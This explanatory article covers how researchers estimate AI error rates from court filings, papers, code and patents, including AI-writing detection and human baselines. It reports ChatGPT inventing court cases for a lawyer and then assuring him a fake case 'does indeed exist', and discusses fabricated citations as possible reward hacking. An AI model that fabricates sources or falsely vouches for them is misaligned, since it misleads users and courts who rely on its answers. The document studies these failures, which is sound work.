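# Estimating AI failure rates from errors left in public records

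## What can a public record reveal about an AI system?

Researchers can study AI systems after their release by searching public documents, such as court filings, scientific papers, program code and patents, for errors that an AI system probably produced. They count these errors to try to estimate how often such systems fail in ordinary use. The evidence consists of artifacts, which are traces of AI use or AI error that remain in public documents without anyone having planned a study. The best-known artifact is a set of six fabricated court decisions.

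The six decisions come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. The judge, Castel (2023), recounted what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the ruling that penalised Mata's lawyers. Steven Schwartz, who did the research for Mata, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's legal database, so he turned to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. He first asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the time limit, and it gave a general answer that cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded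 with cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the resulting document on March 1, 2023 without reading any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases. The judge could not find several of them either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They produced excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a panel of three real judges, and a volume and page in the Federal Reporter, the series that prints federal appeals decisions. But the docket number belonged to one unrelated case and the page to another, and one of the judges sat on a different court of appeals. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, the answer was that it "does indeed exist". The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

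An outsider can learn from this record that ChatGPT fabricated citations to sources that do not exist, in response to requests that Schwartz, a working lawyer, typed for a real purpose, and that nobody at his firm stopped the citations from reaching a court. Outsiders know this only because Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT and handed over his prompts for the sanctions hearing. From the March filing alone, a reader could have established that the cases were missing, but not that ChatGPT had produced them. Even the full record doesn't give a failure rate. Schwartz testified that he had found two of ChatGPT's cases in his database, so some of the output was real. The docket also doesn't show how many other lawyers put similar questions to ChatGPT that spring, or how many of them got sound answers, deleted a bad one before filing, or filed one without the other side noticing.

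### How a well-formed citation can point to nothing

A language model is a program that generates text according to probabilities. In pretraining, developers fit it to a very large collection of text until it assigns high probability to strings that resemble that text. In post-training, they adjust this "base model" so that it answers questions usefully. The basic procedure does not look up facts, although many current products add a search tool.

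A hallucination is a plausible falsehood in a model's output. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They explain such errors through an easier task, sorting candidate statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this by marking as valid every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that the error rate of the generated text is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting, less two correction terms that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So a model must generate errors wherever it cannot sort. Spelling is easy to sort because it follows patterns, while birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text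 appear exactly once, one should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The page number of a little-cited court decision is presumably the same kind of fact as a birthday.

The *form* of a citation, however, is very regular. *GhostCite* (2026) attributes fabricated references to this mismatch: a model can combine a field's most probable authors, venues and technical terms into a reference that fits the template perfectly. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) lists the results, including real surnames from the right field recombined into author lists that match no paper, and titles that nearly paraphrase a real one. Each part looks correct by itself. *Varghese* was put together in much the same way.

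One reason models guess instead of answering "I don't know", according to Kalai and colleagues, is that most tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, which rewards guessing. The wording of the request matters too. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly downloadable models, taken from before and after post-training. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the three base models, and the change was 47.8 percentage points greater in the post-trained versions. (A fourth base model, added later, did fabricate more when asked for citations.) Similarly, the fake cases in Schwartz's session appeared only after he asked for case law. Naboulsi leaves the cause open. Training may have rewarded answers that look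 sourced, or the models may just be following the instruction to cite.

### Why public records, and which ones

Because fabrication is so easy to provoke, researchers also measure it in laboratory tests, which have the advantage that they know which model produced each answer. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. But the researchers chose the passages and the wording, the models had no web search, and nobody checked the answers before they were counted. Topaz and colleagues warn that rates in ordinary use may differ. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, regard laboratory rates as a likely upper bound, because a person who checks the output will remove some of the errors. That is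 reasonable as long as ordinary users do not make harder requests than the researchers did.

Direct evidence of an AI system's failures would be logs of what people asked and what the models answered. These logs belong to the companies that run the models and are full of private conversations. That leaves outsiders with public records, four kinds of which contain errors they can check.

Court filings cite earlier decisions by volume and page. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million known ones and flags those it cannot find. This catches cases that do not exist, but someone still has to read the real ones to check that they support the argument. The *Mata* filing cited nonexistent cases, and Castel found that only one of its genuine authorities supported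 the point for which the lawyers had cited it, and one more did so in part.

Scientific papers list their references, each with a title, authors and often an identifying number, and these can be looked up in large indexes. A reference that the search doesn't find is called an unmatched reference. It may be a fabricated citation, but it may also be a website or report that the indexes don't cover, or a real source whose title the software garbled.

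A code repository holds a program's files and a dated history of every change, or "commit". Some AI coding tools sign their commits with a name, an email address or a co-author line. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,579 signed commits from public projects and ran automatic code checkers on the files just before and after each one. They attributed a defect to the commit only if the defect was new and on a line the commit had changed. Of the four records, code is the only one in which the AI use and the error are often both visible, at least where the tool signed the commit.

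Patents cite earlier patents by number and scientific papers by title, so a reader can look these up as in any paper. The rest of a patent describes an invention and how to make it. That description is much harder to check because no index lists the experiments people have performed.

Citations are by far the most studied of these artifacts, mostly for practical reasons. "A cited reference exists or it does not," as Zhao and colleagues put it, whereas checking an ordinary sentence takes either an expert's time or a second language model, whose own errors then enter the count. Nonexistent sources should also be very rare in careful work by people, so an increase is easy to see. But Zhao and colleagues call invented titles the most detectable form of the problem and think that real sources attached to claims they do not support are more common. A low count of fabricated citations would therefore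 be weak evidence that the rest of a document is sound.

### Errors per what?

Published AI error rates range from a fraction of a percent to nearly 100%. Much of this spread comes from using different denominators. Four quantities are easy to confuse.

The artifact rate is the number of errors per document, counting every document whether or not anyone used AI to write it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports one example, from an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz's group. About one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The same audit also gives a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026, although one in 277 is about 36 per 10,000. Presumably the higher figure counts fabricated references rather than papers, and some papers had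 several.

The rate of errors per AI-assisted document has a smaller denominator because it excludes documents made without AI. Liu and colleagues found that 27,677 of their 302,579 AI-signed commits, or 9.1%, introduced at least one issue. Although this is about 25 times the biomedical figure of one in 277, the two are not directly comparable, because the biomedical figure includes papers written without AI and most of the issues in the code were matters of style and maintenance. Only 1,650 commits, about one in 180, introduced an error that could make a program fail.

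The model failure rate is the share of a model's outputs of a stated kind that contain a stated error. It varies with the model and the conditions of use, so no single rate describes AI in general or even one model. In the 26-model test, the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions of Thai law with and without a search tool. The tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of the other six.

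None of the counts above measures harm per error, which is what people usually care about. Castel wrote that fake opinions waste the time of the opposing side and the court, may deprive a client of the benefit of genuine arguments, and damage the reputation of the judges named as authors. He did not quantify these harms, and the $5,000 penalty was meant to deter, not to compensate. The variation in harm is easier to see in code. Liu and colleagues count one issue for an unused variable that a maintainer removed the next day, and also one for a database query that an attacker might have been able to exploit and that stayed in place for several weeks.

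### From model output to recorded error

These quantities are connected. An AI error enters a count only after a series of things has happened, and in the simplest version one can multiply them:

$$R = N \times a \times k \times f \times s \times d$$

Here $R$ is the expected number of recorded errors that came from AI. The record also contains errors that people made by themselves, which $R$ does not include.

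$N$ is the number of documents, such as the number of briefs filed in a year. It is easy to get for a database of papers but harder for courts, because most American cases are in state courts and nobody has collected those courts' files in one place.

The AI-assisted share, $a$, is the share of documents written wholly or partly with AI. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that it was 89% for biomedical papers in December 2025. That figure includes papers in which a model only polished the English, and those papers contain no references from a model.

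$k$ is the number of model outputs the author used per AI-assisted document. It must have the same unit as the failure rate $f$, so if $f$ is a rate per citation, $k$ is the number of citations taken from the model. A reader of the finished document sees the whole reference list but normally cannot tell which entries came from the model.

$f$ is the model failure rate, for the models and the requests that these authors actually used.

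$s$ is survival, the probability that an error passes every human check and reaches the public record. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations pass moderation at arXiv, a large archive of preprints (papers posted before peer review), and that 85.3% of those in a sample of biology preprints persist into the journal version. Neither figure accounts for errors that authors catch before submitting. The author's own check may well be the most effective one, but it leaves no trace when it works.

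$d$ is the probability that someone notices the error once it is public. In *Mata*, the opposing lawyers noticed it. Charlotin's register of such episodes, *AI Hallucination Cases*, now contains more than 2,000 court decisions. Charlotin includes a case only if a court addressed the AI use, and describes the universe of all fake citations as "necessarily wider". When researchers instead run an automatic check over every document, $d$ is the sensitivity of their method, the share of true cases that it flags.

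Multiplying averages in this way assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, which is probably false. For example, a lawyer who gets ten case citations from a chatbot because he is short of time is also less likely to look them up.

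## How can AI writing be recognised when nobody declared it?

In the equation above, the number of recorded errors depends on the product of the AI-assisted share $a$ and the model failure rate $f$, so a researcher who estimates $a$ at half its true value will estimate $f$ at twice its true value. Many academic authors who use AI do not disclose it. Some coding tools sign their commits, but a paragraph in a paper or court filing has no such signature, so researchers have to infer $a$ from the text.

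The simplest sign is a phrase that only a chatbot would normally write, such as "as an AI language model" or an offer to revise the text further. Authors who paste in an answer without reading it sometimes leave one behind. Such a phrase is close to proof of AI use, unless the document is about chatbots and quotes one. But these phrases are easy to delete, so counting them identifies only the most careless authors and doesn't show how many others used AI. Fabricated citations have the same weakness as a sign of AI use.

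### Words that became too common

A better approach is to look at many documents together. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) borrowed an idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They took 14.4 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to mid-2024 and computed, for every word, the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then extended a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 figures to 2024 and compared this projection with the actual 2024 share. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected that year's abstracts.

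In 2024, the word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. "Potential", already common, rose 4.5 percentage points above its projection. Vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by even one percentage point. Many did during the Covid pandemic, but nearly all were subject-matter words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The excess words of 2024 were nearly all stylistic, and two thirds of them were verbs. It is hard to think of anything except language models that would make biomedical authors take up "delves" and "underscores" in the same year.

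If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, then at least 4.5% of abstracts presumably went through a model. Kobak and colleagues got a higher figure by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 222 rare style words gave an excess of 11.1 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words gave 11.0. They concluded that at least 10% of abstracts from 2024 had gone through a model. This is a lower bound because a model can rewrite an abstract without using any of the listed words.

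Some algebra shows how loose the bound is. Let $h$ be the share of human-written texts that contain a certain word, $m$ the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it, and $q$ the share of all texts that do. Then

$$q = (1-a)\,h + a\,m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{q-h}{m-h}.$$

Researchers can count $q$ and project $h$ from earlier years. They cannot observe $m$ because nobody has labelled the AI-assisted texts, but it cannot exceed 1, and setting $m = 1$ gives the smallest $a$ that fits the data. Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, use the example of "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against a projected 33%. The difference is 17 percentage points, but dividing by $1 - 0.33$ raises the lower bound to 25%.

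Holzwarth and colleagues then tighten the bound by using large groups of words. If a group is large enough, almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one of its words, so $m$ is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. But almost every human-written text then contains one too, and the estimate becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers. They therefore try groups of many sizes, discard those with a standard error above 2.5 points, and keep the highest remaining bound. For abstracts this gives 31% in 2024, more than double the 14% from the simple difference, and 68% in December 2025. The 89% quoted earlier is for papers in which at least one main section shows signs of AI.

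Picking the highest of several noisy bounds must push the result up a little. In a simulation with known answers, the method was off by less than two percentage points, which suggests the algebra is right. But the simulation held human vocabulary constant, so it didn't test the projection of $h$, the weakest part of the method.

By 2025 that projection was three years old. People who read a lot of AI text may have started to write like it, which would make $h$ higher than projected and the estimate of $a$ too high. Other people now avoid "delve" because it looks suspicious, which has the opposite effect. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence for both habits but think both have small effects compared with direct editing by models. They also cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI for writing assistance. That agrees well with their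 estimate of 77% for all of 2025, although the few hundred people who chose to answer a survey about AI are not a random sample of authors.

An error in the projection matters more for countries with mostly native English speakers. In those countries, 92% of papers already contained at least one marker word in 2022, and 96% did in 2025. Elsewhere the share rose from 79% to 95%. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of papers from the first group of countries and 72% from the others were AI-assisted in 2025. These rounded figures imply that if the projected share for human-written papers were one percentage point too low, the 37% estimate would have to fall by ten points or more, and the 72% estimate by less than two. The gap between the two estimates also calls for caution because, as Kobak and colleagues suggest, native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing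 and removing the odd words.

### Treating the corpus as a mixture

Instead of assuming the worst about $m$, one can try to measure it. Weixin Liang and colleagues did this in work that appeared in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In mixture estimation, researchers collect texts from before ChatGPT, have a language model produce comparable texts, and use the word frequencies in each set to calculate how probable any new text $x_i$ would be if a person had written it, $P_H(x_i)$, and if a model had, $P_A(x_i)$. They then treat the real corpus as a blend of the two and choose the value of $a$ that makes the whole corpus most probable, which means maximising

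$$L(a) = \sum_i \log\big[(1-a)\,P_H(x_i) + a\,P_A(x_i)\big].$$

The procedure finds the blend of human and AI-assisted writing that best explains all the texts together, without identifying which texts are AI-assisted. If the only evidence were whether each text contains a certain word, the estimate would again be $(q-h)/(m-h)$. Using many words at once makes the estimate more precise.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites an early estimate that a model had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. By September 2024, Liang's group put the share at 23% for computer-science abstracts on arXiv and 9% for abstracts in the *Nature* family of journals, according to figures that Holzwarth and colleagues collected.

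The measured $m$ is only accurate if the sample of AI text is representative, though, and researchers have to guess which models authors used and what they asked for. A prompt that makes a model rewrite heavily will produce a high $m$ and so a low $a$. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two groups using this approach on computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated $a$ at 18% and 35%. Any failure rate calculated from those estimates would also differ by about a factor of two.

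### Scoring one document at a time

The methods described so far need thousands of documents, but a trained classifier can classify a single one. Its developers train a neural network on many texts of known origin until it scores AI texts high and human texts low. The user then sets a threshold and flags everything above it. Pangram, a commercial product, is the classifier that appears most often in work on public records.

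Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, treat the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate as the key statistics. The false-negative rate is the share of AI text that a detector misses, so sensitivity is one minus this rate. Raising the threshold for labelling text as AI lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate.

If both rates are known, one can correct for them. Of all documents, a share $a$ is AI-assisted, and the detector flags some of these in proportion to its sensitivity. The rest, $1-a$, are human-written, and the detector flags some of these in proportion to its false-positive rate. This is the same equation as before, with "the detector flags it" in place of "it contains the word". Hence

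$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. With a sensitivity of 90%, it works out as follows.

| Flagged share | False-positive rate | Corrected AI-assisted share | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1% | 19% | 4% |
| 18% | 5% | 15% | 24% |
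| 2% | 1% | 1.1% | 49% |

A false-positive rate of 1% hardly matters when AI use is common, but it accounts for nearly half the flags when AI use is rare. If a detector flags 2% of a corpus and its false-positive rate is supposedly 5%, the formula gives a negative share of AI-written documents, so the 5% rate must be wrong for that kind of document.

The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure, because any document from before ChatGPT was almost certainly written by a human. Shah and Levy (2026) studied American federal courts in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, and The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that the AI detector Pangram flagged one of 800 federal complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) from before 2023. Even allowing for chance, this puts the false-positive rate below about 0.7%. *The New Pro Se* (2026) instead scores federal complaints with three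 textual indicators, and counts only the rise above the pre-AI level.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because no archive holds court documents known to come from AI. It also matters more here. Pangram flagged 18% of the federal complaints from early 2026. The true share is about 20% if Pangram catches 90% of AI-assisted complaints, but about 36% if it catches half of them.

### Calibrating on filings that were caught

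In *Detection Objection* (November 2026), researchers at Stanford University tried to supply the missing number. They started with legal filings that cite nonexistent cases, because AI almost certainly had a part in them, as *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) explains. Charlotin's register lists court decisions about such filings. The researchers combined the filings with a set of controls to make PhantomDocket, a benchmark for testing how well detectors recognise AI in legal text. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) puts the number of filings with fake citations at nearly 1,000.

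Two existing detectors, Pangram and EditLens, either failed to recognise AI writing in legal filings or needed extensive tuning first. Stanford HAI suggests two reasons: lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard passages, which gives detectors fewer clues, and developers may not have trained commercial detectors on legal writing.

Depending on its settings, a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County in California. Suppose for illustration that the true share was 36%. Then the setting that flagged 10% would have had a sensitivity of at most 28%, and the setting that flagged 98% would have flagged at least 97% of the human-written complaints. The correction formula doesn't help in the second case, because the sensitivity and false-positive rate are almost equal, which makes the denominator close to zero. Dividing the same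 number of errors by each of the two uncorrected figures would give failure rates that differ almost tenfold.

To avoid depending on such choices, the researchers developed ScoreMix, which calibrates a detector's scores and reports the prevalence of filings that are more similar to the hallucinated filings than to filings from before ChatGPT. From this description, it seems to be mixture estimation again, with detector scores in place of word frequencies and real AI filings in place of text the researchers generated themselves. That would be a clear improvement on guessing at prompts, since the people who produced these filings chose their own models and wrote their own prompts.

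The researchers applied ScoreMix to complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, they found almost no sign of AI in complaints from 2022, but by 2026 they found it in over a third. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share in San Francisco County is also above a third, and that these figures exclude debt-collection cases. The rise was steepest among litigants without a lawyer. Focal News reports that 19% of their complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI in 2024 and 72% in 2026. The share among complaints filed by attorneys was about a third. The overall share is not much higher, so attorneys must have filed most of the complaints.

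Filings with fabricated citations may not be typical of AI-assisted filings. Whoever filed them did not check the cases, so they probably did not rewrite the prose either. Such text should be easier to detect than a lawyer's own draft that a model has polished. If so, PhantomDocket overstates detectors' sensitivity to AI-assisted filings in general, and the estimated shares are too low. Stanford HAI calls its own estimates conservative.

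But the error could also go the other way. If people without lawyers are overrepresented among those whom judges catch, ScoreMix may partly pick up how such people write, with or without AI. The near-zero estimate for 2022 is evidence against a large error of this kind, because people without lawyers were filing complaints then too. The types of document also differ, since fabricated cases presumably turn up mostly in briefs, which argue points of law, while complaints mainly set out facts. On balance, the rise is much better established than the level, and the estimate of a third is more likely to be too low than too high.

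This doesn't mean that a third of the complaints contain AI errors. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who was not involved in the study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document implies nothing about its quality. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, thinks AI could improve the complaints of people with little access to legal knowledge.

### Writers and texts that mislead a detector

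Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors give only a limited signal about court filings, partly because they disproportionately flag non-native English speakers. Many self-represented litigants are non-native speakers. The false-positive rate in the formula is higher for these writers, so an analyst who applies the general rate to them will overestimate their use of AI.

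The natural remedy is to measure how often a detector flags older documents by the same kind of author. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) shows how much this can help with another language, Kazakh. A public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages and generally gave human text higher AI scores than machine text. The researchers then set the thresholds of several "zero-shot" detectors, which rely on the statistics of an existing language model instead of training on labelled examples, so that they flagged 1% of a sample of human Kazakh. These detectors flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human passages, close to the intended rate, but they missed much of the machine text. Detectors fine-tuned on labelled Kazakh passages ranked texts well, but at the default threshold two of them still flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human passages.

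So bias against a group of writers need not ruin an estimate of a corpus share, provided that the group stays the same. It is doubtful that the group has stayed the same in the courts. If chatbots have led people to file complaints who would not have filed before, then complaints from 2022 don't represent them, and any difference in their English will look like AI writing. Still, the mix of people going to court would have to change extremely fast to explain a rise from 19% to 72% in two years.

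Paraphrasing lowers a detector's sensitivity. Georgetown Law cites a test in which rewording AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. That figure probably dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to current products. But the Stanford researchers expect detection to get harder as developers train models to mimic human writing. A sensitivity measured on last year's AI text may therefore be too high for this year's, and an analyst who keeps using it will miss a growing part of the AI-assisted share.

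Mixed authorship is harder to judge because it is unclear what the right answer would be. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) starts with human texts and has AI edit them in eight successive versions. Its detectors include Claude Haiku, a small general-purpose model. Haiku's accuracy on reports fell from 96.4% for the untouched text to 30.7% for the last version, and on news articles from 91.9% to 27.3%. On scientific abstracts it rose from 53.2% to 71.7%. Presumably the model tended to label abstracts as AI-written from the start, and this became more accurate as the edits accumulated. The same detector erred in opposite directions on different kinds of document, which is a good reason to distrust any single published accuracy figure.

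Some developers deal with mixed authorship by not reporting text as AI if a model only polished it. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers, sorts passages into three classes: human, AI-polished and AI-generated. In its developers' test on peer reviews written wholly by a model, it classed between 96.5% and 100% of the passages as AI-generated. Their public demonstration, however, merges the polished class with the human one. This protects people who used a model to correct their English, many of whom are not native speakers. It is also closer to what a study of invented references needs.

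The estimates of Holzwarth and colleagues, which include polished texts, also depend on the length of the text examined. For December 2025, they estimate signs of AI in 54% of Methods sections but 32% of random 255-word passages from those sections. For passages from the Discussion, where authors interpret their results and compare them with earlier work, the figure is 68%. This figure is more useful than the 89% for whole papers for estimating how often models invent references, although even a passage full of AI vocabulary may cite sources that the author found.

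### From a share to an accusation

An analyst can estimate the share of AI writing in a corpus without knowing which documents a detector wrongly flagged, as long as they know roughly how many there were. But anyone who wrote one of those documents could be falsely accused. In the last row of the table, the corrected share of 1.1% could be accurate, and an editor who acted on the flags would still accuse an innocent author about half the time.

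The word "these" is a similar example from vocabulary. Suppose that 68% of abstracts in December 2025 were AI-assisted, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate. The equation for $q$ then implies that "these" appeared in about 58% of the AI-assisted abstracts and 33% of the human ones. Finding the word in an abstract therefore raises the probability of AI use only from 68% to about 79%. But the excess of "these" across a year's abstracts is far too large to be chance.

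A detector with a false-positive rate of one in 800 gives much stronger grounds for suspecting an individual document than a common word does, at least if that rate holds for the document's author. Even then, a flag indicates only that AI probably had a part in the writing. An investigator needs drafts, prompts or an admission like Schwartz's to establish which sentences or citations came from a model.

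## How many of these errors would people have made without AI?

Even someone who knew exactly which documents came from a model would not know which errors to blame on it. People also mistype page numbers, misquote judges and cite papers that nobody can find. The right comparison is with a document that doesn't exist: the same brief or paper as its author would have written it without AI. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the number of errors in document $i$ if its author has AI, and $Y_i(0)$ the number if the author does not. The average of $Y_i(0)$ over all documents is the human baseline, $b$. Subtracting it from the observed artifact rate, $r$, gives the excess, and

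$$\text{attributable share} = \frac{r-b}{r}$$

is the excess as a fraction of all the errors. Nobody can observe $Y_i(0)$ for a document whose author used AI, so every estimate of $b$ has to come from other documents.

A raw count of errors can't show how many people would have made without AI, because the count also rises with the number of papers. The eight computer science conferences in the *GhostCite* archive published 6,118 papers in 2020 and 14,607 in 2025. If 0.89% of papers had an invalid citation in both years, the number of such papers would more than double, from about 54 to 130, even if AI had produced none of the errors.

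### Errors from before language models

About twenty years before ChatGPT, Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* used misprints in citations to estimate how many people read what they cite. Of 4,300 citations to a famous physics paper, 196 (4.6%) contained a misprint. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Most of the people who made these errors had presumably copied the reference from someone else's list. If everyone who introduced a new misprint had read the original and everyone who repeated one had not, the share of readers would be 45/196, or 23%. More careful versions of the model gave 22% and 17%, so the paper's main estimate was about 20%.

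Their argument from coincidence is a little too strong. They count 10,000 possible misprints of a four-digit page number, but only 36 of these change a single digit, so some of the repeats could be accidental, though it is hard to believe that all 78 are. Earlier evidence on copying varies widely. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, their follow-up, reports that one study found 23% of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book, while another found copying in six cases out of seven.

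A single error can enter the record many times through copying. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper called "AugMix" in 16 conference papers. They suspect it came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, because the button returned that title.

Citations to nonexistent sources are rarer than misprinted citations to real ones, but they also predate language models. One paper at the 2022 USENIX Security conference, held before ChatGPT's release, cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from another conference's 2021 proceedings. Xu and colleagues checked those proceedings and found no such paper.

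People also make many other mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. Human reviewers confirmed 83.2% of a sample of its flags, and it caught 60% of the errors that the researchers planted in other papers. If both rates hold generally, the papers contain an average of about $4.66 \times 0.832 / 0.60$, or 6.5, mistakes each.

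Papers from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a machine learning conference, already averaged 4.1 flagged mistakes. One described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. Many readers would call the same error a hallucination if it appeared in a 2025 paper.

By 2025 the ICLR figure had risen to 5.2. At NeurIPS, another large AI conference, it rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The NeurIPS increase remained when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices don't explain all of it. They describe the growth as steady. If it was, part of the ICLR increase came before ChatGPT, and an analyst who used 2018 as the baseline would wrongly attribute that part to AI.

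Court briefs also contained made-up and mistaken citations before ChatGPT. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point to *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, a Puerto Rico case in which a court document from December 2009 discusses a made-up citation. They call such fabrications rare but give no rate. Ordinary slips are easier to find. The researchers planted errors in some excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, then tested whether AI systems could find them. Some of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers, and the paper lists 17 of them. One brief cited volume 216 of the Federal Reporter instead of volume 276. That typing error would count as a hallucination under the rule the researchers use to score language models, which covers any citation that leads to no case or to a different case from the one named.

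Unmatched citations are much more common than wrong ones. The briefs that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson collected contained 27,949 distinct citations, and 2,854 of them, about 10%, were missing from CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database. Most of these were references to commercial databases. When the researchers gave AI checkers 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacked, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A study that counted every unmatched citation as invented would therefore report a serious hallucination problem even in briefs from 2012, before lawyers had tools like ChatGPT.

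### Four ways to estimate the baseline

The simplest way to estimate a baseline is to count errors in similar documents written before language models. For *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked the proceedings of four computing conferences from 2021 and 2025. Ignoring small slips, they looked for cited titles that did not exist at the cited location, and found none in 2021 and 38 across 13 papers in 2025. The true rate in 2021 could still have been above zero. Finding no cases in 200 papers, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Bienz and colleagues also could not verify that AI had produced any of the 38, since no paper acknowledged using it for citations.

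This design assumes that nothing else changed between the two dates. Researchers with many years of data can relax that assumption by projecting the earlier trend forward and measuring how far the later data depart from it. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson did this for the share of federal civil plaintiffs who sue without a lawyer. The average share rose 5.6 percentage points, from 11.33% before ChatGPT to 16.94% after it. It grew by 0.08 points a year before ChatGPT and by 3.0 points a year afterwards. By late 2025 it was about eight points above the projected trend. This version of the design assumes instead that the old trend would have continued, which is more believable over one year than over five.

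Another option is to subtract the change in error rate in a group that adopted AI less from the change in a group that adopted it more. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' error rates equally. It assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without AI and, in its simplest form, that the comparison group hardly used AI.

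The assumption that the comparison group used little or no AI fails badly in science. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) compares the same first authors over time and estimates that the AI-generated share of sentences rose after ChatGPT by 6.6 percentage points outside English-speaking countries and by 4.6 points within them. If errors rise in proportion to use, subtracting the change in errors in English-speaking countries from the change elsewhere would remove about 70% of AI's effect along with the unrelated changes. An analyst could correct for this by dividing the remainder by 0.3, but that would also more than triple the statistical error. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) also compares language groups, but explicitly draws no causal conclusion because every researcher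 had access to the models and nobody observed who used them.

Courts offer a somewhat better comparison group. Some people without lawyers file complaints on standard court forms, which leave less room for generated prose. Cohen-Sasson calls these complaints a "quasi-control" because the people filing them may still have asked a chatbot what to write.

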